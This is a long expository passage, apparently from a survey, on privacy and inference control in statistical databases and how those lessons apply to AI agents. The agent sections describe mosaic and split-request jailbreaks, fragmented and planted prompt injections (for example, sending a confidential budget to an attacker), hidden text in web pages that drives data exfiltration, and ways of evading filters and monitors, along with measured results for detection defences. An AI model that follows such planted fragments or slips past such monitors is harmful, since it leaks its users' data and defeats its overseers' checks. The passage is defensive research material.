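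To see why ranges are easier, let *T*ₖ be the number of cases among the *k* youngest patients. The answer to a question about a range is the difference between two of these running totals, and each total is either equal to the previous one or 1 higher. A computer can quickly find the largest and smallest values of *T*ₖ − *T*ₖ₋₁ that fit these conditions, using methods that find shortest routes on a map. If the two values are equal, the answers reveal patient *k*'s diagnosis. This method fails when questions can combine ranges on two scales, such as age and income. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this case is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

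For other questions, they proposed an approximate auditor that prevents every leak but may also refuse safe questions. The short proof of safety suggests a simple way to build one. Before answering, the auditor looks for the two possible databases for each person. It answers only if it finds them all within a time limit, so every answer is proved safe, but it may refuse a safe question because the search was too slow. It would also have to be simulatable, or its refusals might reveal something.

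### Which questions are easy to audit

Jonsson and Krokhin worked out which types of question an auditor can check quickly when each value comes from a finite list.

| Question | Possible values | Difficulty of auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values only, or lowest values only | Any finite list of numbers | Fast |
| Both highest and lowest values | 0 and 1 | coNP-complete |
| Total, or ordinary average | 0 and 1 | coNP-complete |
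| Whether the total is odd or even | 0 and 1 | Fast |
| Median | 0 and 1 | coNP-complete |
| Geometric mean | 0 and 1 | Fast |
| Geometric mean | 1 and 2 | coNP-complete |

Odd-or-even questions are easy to audit because the auditor can solve them as simultaneous equations. The geometric mean of *n* values is the *n*th root of their product. If every value is 0 or 1, it shows only whether anyone in the group has a 0. If every value is 1 or 2, it shows exactly how many people have a 2, so auditing it is as hard as auditing a total. The same diagnoses could therefore be easy or hard to audit, depending on which numbers the database uses to record them.

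(Jonsson and Krokhin's argument for medians uses groups of three, which an auditor can in fact check quickly. Medians of five are hard enough to support their conclusion.)

They proved that auditing every type of question outside their fast class is coNP-complete, assuming a conjecture about constraint satisfaction problems, a broad family of puzzles. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved the conjecture in 2017, so the classification no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

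An auditor may also need to know whether the answers have narrowed a value to a few possibilities. Jonsson and Krokhin found types of question for which it is easy to check whether the answers reveal someone's value exactly, but coNP-complete to check whether they leave only two possibilities. An auditor that quickly finds exact leaks may therefore be unable to check for partial ones in a reasonable time.

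All these hardness results describe the worst case. In practice, programs that solve such problems can often handle large instances, and an online auditor can refuse any question it doesn't finish checking in time. As far as anyone knows, the results rule out an auditor that is always fast, never misses a leak and never refuses a safe question.

### How much noise prevents reconstruction

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003) that even an auditor with unlimited computing time can't protect a database that has to answer too many questions too accurately. In their model, each of *n* people has a secret value of 0 or 1. A user can choose any group and ask how many of its members have a 1. To protect individuals, the database changes each answer by up to *E*.

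Suppose an attacker asks for the total of every possible group and then looks for a candidate database whose totals are all within *E* of the answers. At least one exists, since the true database qualifies. If *m* people have a 1 in the true database but a 0 in the candidate, the total for that group is *m* in the true database and 0 in the candidate. Both totals are within *E* of the same answer, so *m* is at most 2*E*. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people have a 0 in the true database but a 1 in the candidate, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4*E* people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 values right but doesn't know which ones are wrong.

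Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack. The attacker asks roughly *n*(log *n*)² questions about random groups, then uses a standard optimisation method to find values that fit the answers. They proved that this attack recovers almost the whole database if the errors grow more slowly than √*n* as the database gets larger.

The threshold is √*n* because of how mistakes add up in a random group. Suppose a candidate database is wrong about a tenth of the people. In a random group, some mistakes raise the total and others lower it, but they rarely cancel out exactly. The candidate's total typically differs from the true one by an amount proportional to √*n*, or more if most of the mistakes go the same way. If the noise is much smaller than this difference, a random question has a good chance of showing that the candidate is wrong, and enough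 questions will rule out nearly all the bad candidates.

The theorem assumes that users can ask many questions about any groups they like, so a database can avoid it by limiting the number of questions or the choice of groups. Dinur and Nissim showed that, in their model, noise of roughly √*T* is enough to protect the data from a user who can ask only *T* questions. For 400 questions, that is about 20. If a study of 10,000 randomly chosen people finds that half have a disease, chance alone could easily have changed the count by 50, so a researcher might hardly notice the extra noise.

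### Outside knowledge and absolute promises

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without that access. Cynthia Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, someone knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database gives the average height of Lithuanian women, this person can work out Gross's height, even though the database contains no information about her.

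The general proof uses the exclusive-or, as in the example with two coins. Let *w* be a string of bits from the database's answers, and let *s* be a secret of the same length. Suppose the attacker knows the bitwise exclusive-or of *w* and *s* from an outside source. If the attacker can't predict *w* at all, this alone reveals nothing about *s*. But once the database supplies *w*, the attacker can calculate *s*. A little noise in the answers doesn't prevent this, because the technique in Dwork's full proof extracts the same bits from slightly different answers.

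The proof assumes that the attacker learns something unpredictable from the database, which is true of any useful database. It also puts no limits on the attacker's outside knowledge. That makes the general attack artificial, because somebody would have had to combine the secret with the database's answers in advance. The Gross example is more realistic, since a friend could easily have made a remark about her height.

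One response is to specify what users know. Miklau and Suciu (2006) extended their definition of a secure data release to include an adversary's prior knowledge, and proposed ways to measure partial disclosures. But such a guarantee applies only to the knowledge that someone thought to include.

### Differential privacy

Dwork, Nissim, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith proposed a different guarantee, differential privacy. Under it, the database gives any particular answer with nearly the same probability, whatever any one person's record contains. Gross's acquaintance can still learn her height from the average, but would have learned practically the same thing if any one woman's record had been different.

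Formally, take any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible answers. A method of answering is differentially private with privacy loss ε if

Pr[the answer from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the answer from *D*′ is in *S*].

For a small ε, e^ε is close to 1, so the answer gives little evidence about which of the two databases is the real one.

A common way to achieve this is to add random noise that is usually small and occasionally large. One person's record can change a count by at most 1, so the average size of the noise must be 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, a count is off by 10 on average. An attacker might ask how many of a hospital's patients have a disease, then ask the same question about everyone except Ann. The true answers differ by 1 if Ann has the disease and by 0 if she doesn't, but the noise in the two answers changes that difference by 15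 on average.

The privacy losses of separate answers add up. If each answer has ε = 0.1, ten answers have a total loss of at most 1. Suppose the attacker already knows every other patient's diagnosis and thinks there is a 10% chance that Ann has the disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. Answers with a total loss of ε can multiply these odds by at most e^ε.

| Number of answers | Total privacy loss | Most the odds can grow | Highest probability the attacker can reach |
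|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.105 times | 10.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 times | 23.2% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times | 94.3% |

These are upper limits, and the attacker will usually learn less. But after 50 answers the guarantee is too weak to be much use to Ann. The database's owner therefore sets a budget for the total loss and stops answering when it is used up. To answer 50 questions within a budget of 1, the owner would have to reduce ε to 0.02 for each answer, which raises the average noise from 10 to 50. That may be acceptable for a count of several thousand patients, but not for a ward of 60. If the owner accepts a small chance that the guarantee fails, later methods of adding up the losses require the noise to grow only roughly with the square root of the number of questions, which fits Dinur and Nissim's threshold.

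The budget avoids several of the problems that auditors face. The owner doesn't have to work out what a set of answers implies, because the losses add up in the same way whatever the questions were. Outside knowledge doesn't increase the loss, so the owner doesn't need to list what users know. If every answer uses the same amount of the budget, users can predict when the database will stop answering, so its refusal reveals nothing about the data. However, users can share their answers, so they have to share one budget.

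Differential privacy limits how much changing one record can affect an answer, so its protection is weaker when records are linked. If the five members of a family always catch a disease together, changing all their records can alter a count by 5. An answer with ε = 0.1 could then change an observer's estimate of the odds that the family had the disease by a factor of up to e^0.5, or about 1.65. *How To Deal with Database Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) lists variants of differential privacy that measure such correlations and add more noise to account for them.

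Differential privacy also doesn't protect a secret that many records reveal together. A construction company's orders could show that it has started a large project even if no single order changed the statistics much.

### Safe systems without a general checker

Thuraisingham's theorem applies to a checker that must judge every database correctly. It doesn't show that every database leaks, or that nobody can prove a particular database safe. The halting problem is also undecidable, but a program that only counts to ten clearly stops. Some programming languages allow only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, so every program written in them stops.

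Database designers can likewise choose a restricted system whose safety they can prove. Dobkin and colleagues' limits on overlap, the Chinese Wall and Marks's test all give firm but narrow guarantees without needing a program that can detect every possible leak.

The drawback is that restricted systems refuse many harmless requests. Thuraisingham recalls that after her 1998 talk in Melbourne, someone suggested that the only way to prevent inference through data mining was to release no samples of the data. She objected that this could withhold data that were definitely safe. She also describes a less drastic approach by Chris Clifton, who calculated how small a sample must be for any patterns found in it to be unreliable. Several groups could still pool their samples, so the owner would have to keep track of what each group had received.

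Dwork's theorem and Dinur and Nissim's, by contrast, don't depend on what a checker can compute. Limiting the checker to simpler rules would not help a database that has to answer unlimited questions about any group accurately, or one that has to be useful and also meet Dalenius's standard. The designer has to accept noisier answers, fewer questions or a weaker promise.

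## Which database lessons carry over from secrets to instructions

The database theorems are about people learning secrets, but a fragmented instruction makes an agent do something, and the attacker may learn nothing from it. Some of the database results still hold for agents, others hold only for agents that answer questions about data, and some don't hold at all.

### Who combines the pieces

In the payroll example, a colleague works out a salary in private, where the database's owner can neither see nor prevent it. With planted fragments, the attacker supplies the pieces, and the victim's agent combines them on a system that the victim controls. Inference control is also meant to protect secrecy, whereas a defence against planted fragments is meant to protect integrity, by stopping untrusted people from corrupting data or controlling what a system does.

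In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues came close to describing this reversal. They were mainly concerned with split requests, which they called mosaic prompts. A user asks for several ordinary pieces of code in separate conversations, then assembles them into malware. In their extreme case, a filter lets the model give only two answers. The user tells the model to treat one as 0 and the other as 1, asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time, and reconstructs the whole text from answers that are each allowed.

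A user of mosaic prompts has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits the attack. But Glukhov and colleagues added that when a model's outputs go to a tool, such as an email program, the tool may combine them itself. When an attacker plants fragments instead, the agent combines them.

A later paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to force a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to learn something from permitted outputs, and can succeed partly. The paper associates prompt injection with security adversaries and split requests with inferential ones. Planted fragments have features of both, because the attacker wants a particular forbidden action but gets it from pieces that each look acceptable.

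### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

The standard rules for secrecy and integrity are mirror images. Bell and LaPadula's model, which multilevel databases follow, stops secrets from moving down to people with low clearance. In 1977, Ken Biba proposed a model in which a high integrity label marks data or a program as trustworthy. *Modeling Integrity*, a university lecture by Young, calls the best-known version of Biba's model the dual of Bell and LaPadula's.

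| | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | Data at its own level or below | Data at its own level or above |
| A program may write to | Data at its own level or above | Data at its own level or below |
| The rules prevent | Secrets from reaching untrusted people | Untrusted data from reaching trusted programs |

Suppose an office agent has a high integrity label because it can send out confidential files. Under Biba's rules, it may not read a stranger's email, which has a low label. Its owner could instead give it a low label so that it can read the email. Glukhov and colleagues, who adapted both models to systems built around language models, added a rule that a tool may carry out only instructions from a source with the same label or a higher one. The agent with the low label therefore can't use the file-sending tool, which has a high label. In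 the meeting-papers example, either arrangement prevents the budget from being sent out, even if nobody notices how the three fragments fit together.

The two sets of rules imply that integrity labels avoid much of the aggregation problem. Secrecy labels fail when several Unclassified items together reveal something Secret, because the combination needs a higher label than any of its parts. With integrity labels, anything that depends on a stranger's text gets a low label, and adding more text from strangers doesn't make it trustworthy. A program can therefore label the combination correctly without understanding it. Integrity labels don't prevent the reverse problem, in which trusted parts cause harm together, such as two well-meant tools that in combination publish a private file.

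Glukhov and colleagues admitted that the rules alone are too restrictive for most practical systems. They suggested exceptions for text reduced to an approved template, such as a meeting request with gaps for the sender, date and time. A classifier chooses the template, and the rest of the email never reaches the trusted program. The attacker can still choose what goes in the gaps, so a template with a gap for an archive's address would still allow part of the meeting-papers attack.

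The symmetry is also incomplete. Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* point out that a program can't leak a secret it hasn't read, but can introduce bad information without having read any. An agent that has read only trusted documents may still get an address wrong and send the budget to another company. *Information Integrity Policies*, by Li, Mao and Zdancewic, likewise argues that rules about information flow give a weaker form of integrity than people need in practice.

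A proof about secrecy doesn't automatically cover integrity either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions about how the model responds, that a monitor can limit leaks by permanently withdrawing vulnerable tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof doesn't cover attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything.

### Stopping an action before it runs

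Once a database has released a fact, its owner can't take it back. But an agent that has read every fragment still has to call a tool before it can do harm, and the software that carries out the call can block it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) distinguishes a guard, which examines a text before anyone uses it, from a monitor, which watches a running program and can stop it before each action. The paper shows mathematically that no guard can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever delete a customer's file. A monitor only has to stop the program when its next action is to delete one, so it can prevent every such deletion without stopping any program that doesn't attempt one. This works only if someone has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action.

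The advantage disappears once the action has run, because a sent email is as hard to take back as a released fact. It also disappears if the harm lies in the text the agent delivers, such as false medical advice. The monitor then has to judge the text before delivery, so it faces the same problem as the guard.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for checking an agent's actions. In 480 test runs, hidden text in web page previews made an agent send secret data to an attacker about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's answer to the user missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the data over several requests also got it past simple leak detectors, just as requesting a few records at a time gets around a limit on the size of a database answer. Network controls, such as allowing connections only to approved domains, worked considerably better than defences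 in the prompt. The agent ran on one small open model with the secret already in its context, so the 89% rate is weak evidence about newer agents.

### What permitted answers reveal

In split requests and accumulated reads, as in database inference, someone combines permitted answers to learn something. In a 2024 experiment, Glukhov and colleagues had one language model break dangerous multiple-choice questions into innocent-looking ones. That model sent these to a larger model protected by filters, then used the answers to choose among the original options.

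They measured how much more strongly the attacking model came to believe the correct answer. If it gives that answer probability *p* before the attack and *p*′ afterwards, the leak is

*p*′ log(*p*′/*p*).

With natural logarithms, a ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98, while a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores 0.02. On biology questions, the average leak was 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another. A standard attack that tried to get the forbidden answer directly scored 0.43 and 0.28, and set off the filters more often.

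Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence that returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a blank. If one answer could leak up to 2 units and the limit is 0.5, then *t* is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so honest users also get an answer only a quarter of the time. If the same limit has to cover ten questions whose leaks simply add up, *t* falls to 0.025. They also proved a more general bound on how much honest users can learn from any system that meets such a limit.

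In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) applies the aggregation problem to agents that share a task. Even if each agent reads only data it is allowed to see, the combined result may reveal more than the user is allowed to know. Tallam traces this problem to statistical databases and classified information, and considers it unsolved in general. Agents make it harder because nobody has a formal description of how the model combines its sources, the agents may choose sources during the task, and the user may not know which ones contributed.

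Tallam treats this as separate from prompt injection because it would remain even if no text could mislead an agent. In one example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's value, but a relevant committee memo is restricted. Tallam argues that the system must not present the summary as complete. But the analyst could infer from a notice that something is missing that a restricted document exists. Databases have the same problem, as when the gaps in the flight numbers revealed secret flights.

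### Which impossibility results apply

If an agent answers questions from the kind of database a theorem describes, the theorem still applies, because the answers reveal the same information with or without the agent. The theorem carries over to planted fragments only if its proof's assumptions hold for an agent that reads text and acts on it.

| Result | Planted fragments | Accumulated reads |
|---|---|---|
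| Harmless parts can form a harmful whole | By proof | By proof |
| No program can detect every case | By proof for an idealised agent, otherwise by analogy | By proof, if the rules are rich enough |
| Auditing is coNP-complete | Not at all | By proof, for exact totals of yes-or-no data |
| Many accurate answers allow reconstruction | Not at all | By proof, if users can choose any groups |
| Outside knowledge defeats absolute promises | By analogy | By proof |

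Amer and colleagues proved the result for an idealised agent. The proof about harmless parts comes from work on tools, so extending it to fragments is an inference. The other entries are also inferences.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that two sets of abilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together, such as reading private files and posting to a public website. The same reasoning applies to two fragments of an instruction that an agent acts on only after reading both, so approving each fragment separately can't guarantee safety. Spera acknowledges that the logical point is old. A program can quickly check a whole set of abilities, but only if somebody has written down which abilities combine to produce which others.

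**Undecidability.** In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to language models. Under this theorem, no program can always determine whether another program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all code into harmful and harmless. They noted that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs and memory are limited. *SoK* (2025) claims more broadly that predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem.

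Amer and colleagues' analysis doesn't support that broader claim. Their proof concerns a recipient with unlimited time and memory that exactly carries out any program encoded in a message. For such a recipient, a search can confirm that a message is harmful but may never confirm that it is safe, as with a search for leaks in a database. They state that reading documents doesn't by itself make an agent this kind of recipient.

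A real agent stops after a limited number of steps, so its owner could rehearse a task in a sealed copy of the system. The rehearsal might mislead, because the model can respond differently the next time and web pages can change. More testing can reduce these problems, but it can't overcome undecidability. Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate for filters in ordinary use. They left mosaic attacks out of their analysis.

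Glukhov and colleagues' second argument also covers texts of limited length. If a user may know any secret code, then any harmless-looking output could be an encoded forbidden text, so a filter must block everything or nothing. This argument is weaker for planted fragments, because the agent has to do the decoding and its owner can see everything it reads, including the key, which the attacker would have to plant too. One document could contain a random string and another the instruction combined with that string by exclusive-or. As with the two coins, neither document alone would reveal anything about the instruction, although a filter might detect that both contain gibberish.

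The proof that auditing is coNP-complete relies on exact totals, which a collection of emails doesn't supply, so it doesn't show that screening fragments is intractable. The nearest result for prompts is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which uses time-lock puzzles. These are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. An attacker hides an instruction in a puzzle. A model that runs for long enough can solve it and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

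The proof uses specially constructed models and assumes that secure puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues reply that attacks in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone used them. Their result is a reason not to rely on a small filter that uses little compute to screen what a much more capable agent reads. A monitor on tool calls avoids this trick, because the agent must solve the puzzle before it can make the call to send a file. They also proved a limit on filtering outputs, but it applies to outputs whose harm is difficult to judge.

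**Reconstruction.** Dinur and Nissim's attacker needs approximate answers to many questions about the same hidden values. Someone who plants fragments writes text and may get no answers, so their theorem doesn't apply. The two attacks are loosely similar when the attacker can practise on a copy of the agent, because each failure helps show what might work. In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues made a similar comparison, describing the search for inputs that fool a model as a form of inference.

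**Outside knowledge.** An agent's owner can record everything the agent reads, so the closed-world assumption fits agents better than it fitted database users. But the agent's model also draws on its training, and models in *Divide and Inject* sometimes guessed a missing fragment.

An attacker can also use honest documents already in place. Suppose a company tells its agent to send suppliers whatever documents their order forms request. The attacker needs only an order form that requests the confidential budget. A filter that reads only outside text would miss the company rule that makes the form dangerous. This attack resembles Dwork's argument, in which a harmless answer becomes revealing because of something the database's owner didn't consider. Her theorem doesn't cover this case, however. For split requests, Glukhov and colleagues' limit on leaks has the same weakness as Miklau and Suciu's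 guarantee, since it covers only the prior beliefs included in the calculation.

### Why noise doesn't carry over

Adding noise protects a database because a slightly wrong count can still be useful. There is no obvious way to do the same with instructions, because rewording a planted instruction usually preserves its meaning, and changing one digit of an account number sends a legitimate payment to the wrong person.

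Leaving out documents at random doesn't solve this. If an agent reads each document with probability 1/2, two fragments of an attack both reach it a quarter of the time, but so do two documents that a legitimate task needs. Refusing tool calls at random also disrupts legitimate tasks, and an attacker can try again. If the system blocks three quarters of all calls and every call it lets through succeeds, an attacker with 15 attempts has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁵) of at least one success. That one success can do all the harm the attacker wanted if it is a fraudulent payment, whereas a small leak of secret data may be tolerable.

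*Quantification of integrity* (2014) helps explain the difference. It defines contamination, the mirror image of leakage, as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. It also measures suppression, the loss of correct information through noise, errors or an attacker's influence. Such a loss can ruin a task without exposing a secret, and the paper finds no interesting counterpart to suppression in secrecy.

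Something like differential privacy might still work for tasks that summarise many sources. Suppose an agent recommends a hotel from 500 reviews, using a method that lets one changed review multiply the probability of any recommendation by at most e^0.1. Changing three reviews could then multiply it by at most e^0.3, or about 1.35. That limit would be useless for paying an invoice, because the right payment has to depend on a single document.

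### Listing actions and listing meanings

An attacker can word a plan to steal the budget in endless ways and split each version in many places. But to email the budget to the attacker, the agent has to call a tool that takes a recipient and an attachment. If the tool sends attachments only to approved addresses, it won't send the budget to the attacker's address, however the fragments are worded. Amer and colleagues also favour controlling an agent's actions over trying to judge the text that requests them in advance.

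A program can also enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, but such a list only covers specific wordings, and the meeting-papers fragments contain no phrase worth banning. A list of banned meanings would have to include every statement that could become dangerous when combined with another, and most of those statements are useful in honest work.

Lists of actions have gaps too. Amer and colleagues point out that some harmful programs take only ordinary actions, such as writing a file, and do harm through what they write. Sending the budget to an approved accountant may be what the user wants one day and a serious mistake the next, although the tool call is identical. Amer and colleagues also warn that blocking more isn't always safer, because a system may block a message that would have alerted someone to a danger. For example, barring an agent from emailing outside addresses stops it from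 sending the budget to a thief, but also from warning a customer about a faulty product.

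## Screening fragments and monitoring histories in agents

A list of permitted actions can't catch a harmful action that looks just like an ordinary one, so developers also try to detect attacks. They can screen each piece of text as it arrives, or examine a longer record of what the agent has read and done. This resembles the choice between checking each database query by itself and auditing the whole query history.

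### Filters that read one input at a time

A typical filter is a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each tool result before the agent reads it and blocks any result that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen such filters on the kind of text agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two collections of simulated tasks, so that every result was known to be harmless, and then added known attacks. The two collections were AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, travel and workplace chat, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. A third collection, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with instructions planted in them.

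The table gives results for five of the filters. The second column uses each filter's default threshold and counts a task as blocked if the filter flags any of its harmless results. The other columns use a threshold at which the filter flags 1% of harmless text.

| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
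| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on similar BIPIA texts, but it gave the message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00. Horizon-Labs's training data did not overlap with any of the tests, but it did include tool results with planted instructions. Liu concluded that filters work on text whose form resembles their training examples. All the attacks were complete instructions from public collections. Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because a real attacker could adapt.

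Even a 1% false-alarm rate per tool result is high for a long task. If false alarms are independent, a task with 20 harmless tool results has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of being blocked, and one with 100 results has a 63% chance.

These filters cannot distinguish the fragments of a perfectly split instruction from harmless text because, as with the two coins whose exclusive-or is secret, each fragment is as likely to appear in harmless text as in an attack. A filter that flags 1% of harmless text will also flag 1% of the fragments, and changing the threshold changes both rates equally. In the meeting-papers example, an honest colleague could have written the same description of the papers word for word, so any filter that reads only that text must give both versions the same score.

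Real fragments often keep some of their meaning. In *Divide and Inject*, one fragment and the general prompt to combine fragments were sometimes enough for the attack to succeed, so a filter would have had something to find in those cases. But the paper didn't test any filters.

The closest measurement comes from a test of split requests in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse, and had a weaker model break them into innocent-looking ones. They tested whether Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, could distinguish these from pieces of permitted questions. They measured AUC, the chance that the filter scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.60 for split requests and 0.71 for ordinary attempts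 to get around a model's safeguards. Training the filter on the same kinds of attack raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. Splitting a question into more pieces made each piece look more harmless.

Splitting an attack into more fragments also gives a filter more chances to catch one. If the filter has an independent 20% chance of catching each of four fragments, it catches at least one 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and losing one fragment may ruin the attack. But an attacker can plant spare copies, and the filter also has four chances to raise a false alarm when a harmless task reads four documents.

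A filter that reads only the incoming text also can't take the user's request into account. An email asking for an invoice to be forwarded to the accounts department is routine if the user has told the agent to handle invoices. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) therefore argues for judging a planted instruction together with the user's task and the system around the agent. Liu tested a simple version of this by giving two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the two agent collections, fewer than the best specialised filters. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, finds that existing defences neglect tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. Planted fragments are especially hard to recognise in such tasks because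 the agent is supposed to base its actions on outside text.

### Reading the answer together with the input

Fragments that look harmless on arrival may be easier to recognise once a model starts combining them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found this at Anthropic while testing filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). The company's earlier filters included one that read only the input and another that read only the output. Attackers had got past them by scattering a question through computer code and telling the model to reassemble it.

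The researchers replaced them with a single classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it, together with everything that came before. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new system's rate was about half the old one's, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

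A later version adds only 3.5% as much computation as the original system did. It first runs a very simple check on numbers the main model has already computed while writing, then sends only the exchanges that look suspicious, roughly 5.5%, to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

This success may not transfer to planted fragments. Weapons are a narrow subject that a classifier can learn to recognise, but emailing a budget is normal office work. An agent also doesn't have to write out the combined instruction before acting on it. The nearest equivalent to the answer is the tool call the agent is about to make, which a monitor can compare with the user's request.

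### Monitors that follow a whole session

A session monitor is usually another language model that reads the record of a task as it grows. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors of this kind for split requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups, including versions of Chen's, on about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some records, a user had split requests into three to thirteen steps. Others contained a complete instruction planted in a tool result.

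The table shows how many attacks several monitors caught when Pramod and colleagues let them flag up to 10% of harmless records. All the monitors ran on Gemma 4, an open model.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Split requests caught | Planted instructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole session so far | The combined aim of all the messages | 95.6% | No usable threshold |
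| User messages and tool results so far (Chen's basic prompt) | The chance of a harmful goal | 94.4% | No usable threshold |
| The whole session so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Quotations that another model picks from the session | The quoted evidence | 93.2% | 99.5% |

Reading the history clearly helped with split requests, but for planted instructions, whether a monitor rated text or actions mattered more. The two monitors with no usable threshold flagged at least 63% and 86% of harmless records. This is partly because the harmless records included the same planted text, which the agent had ignored, so the test counted correctly detecting that text as a false alarm.

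None of the records contained an instruction planted in fragments. A monitor that rates actions seems the better choice for such attacks because it doesn't need any of the text to look malicious. But if it reads the whole session, the fragments might mislead it too. In the meeting-papers example, the session contains a plausible reason for every step. A monitor that saw only the user's request and the planned email to an unknown address might be more likely to flag the email. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Rauno Arike and others that found monitors often do better when they are shown less.

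A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the attacker's goal. The monitor that rated the latest action in light of the whole session did this in 94.9% of cases with planted instructions, but in only 43.3% with split requests. The best result for split requests was 49.5%. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during harmless preparatory steps. Even when the agent refused as soon as a request became harmful, the action-rating monitors flagged 28 to 48% of the records on most of the models tested.

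These results come from artificial conversations, which a single model completed while also simulating every tool's output. Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores don't show how well a monitor would perform against a deliberate adversary.

Rereading the history also takes a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads the whole history after each of 200 messages reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 messages, compared with 200 for a filter that reads each message once. Saving earlier computations reduces the work, as does sending only suspicious cases to the more compute-intensive model.

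### FragBench and links between sessions

A session monitor can still miss an attack spread over several sessions. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using 24 reported cyberattack campaigns. The researchers split each attack into 4 to 16 requests and sent each request in a separate session to an agent with simulated targets. They had rewritten the requests until a filter that judged prompts one at a time let them through, so by design that filter performed close to chance on the finished collection.

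Their detector looks for connections between the agent's actions:

1. Each tool call and each tool result becomes a point in a graph.
2. The program links a call to its result, consecutive events to each other, and events in the same session. It also links events that mention the same file, web address or computer, and can link events with nearly identical instructions to a tool.
3. It groups linked events into chains. Strong links are enough by themselves, while weak links count only if several agree.
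4. A trained classifier scores each event using 121 numbers that describe the event and its neighbours, such as which tool the agent used and whether the call failed. A chain receives the highest score of any event in it.

Mehta and colleagues compared seven classifiers by their F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of alarms that are real and recall *R* is the share of harmful events that raise an alarm. The four that passed information along the graph scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The other three, which used only the 121 numbers, scored between 0.88 and 0.91. One consumer graphics card was enough for all seven.

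The results show that events can reveal an attack even when a filter passes every prompt. But the scores are hard to interpret because Mehta and colleagues logged attacks they actually ran, then used a language model to generate the logs of harmless sessions. They matched several features of the logs, such as length, but acknowledge that other differences may remain. A classifier could have learned to distinguish real logs from generated ones rather than attacks from harmless sessions.

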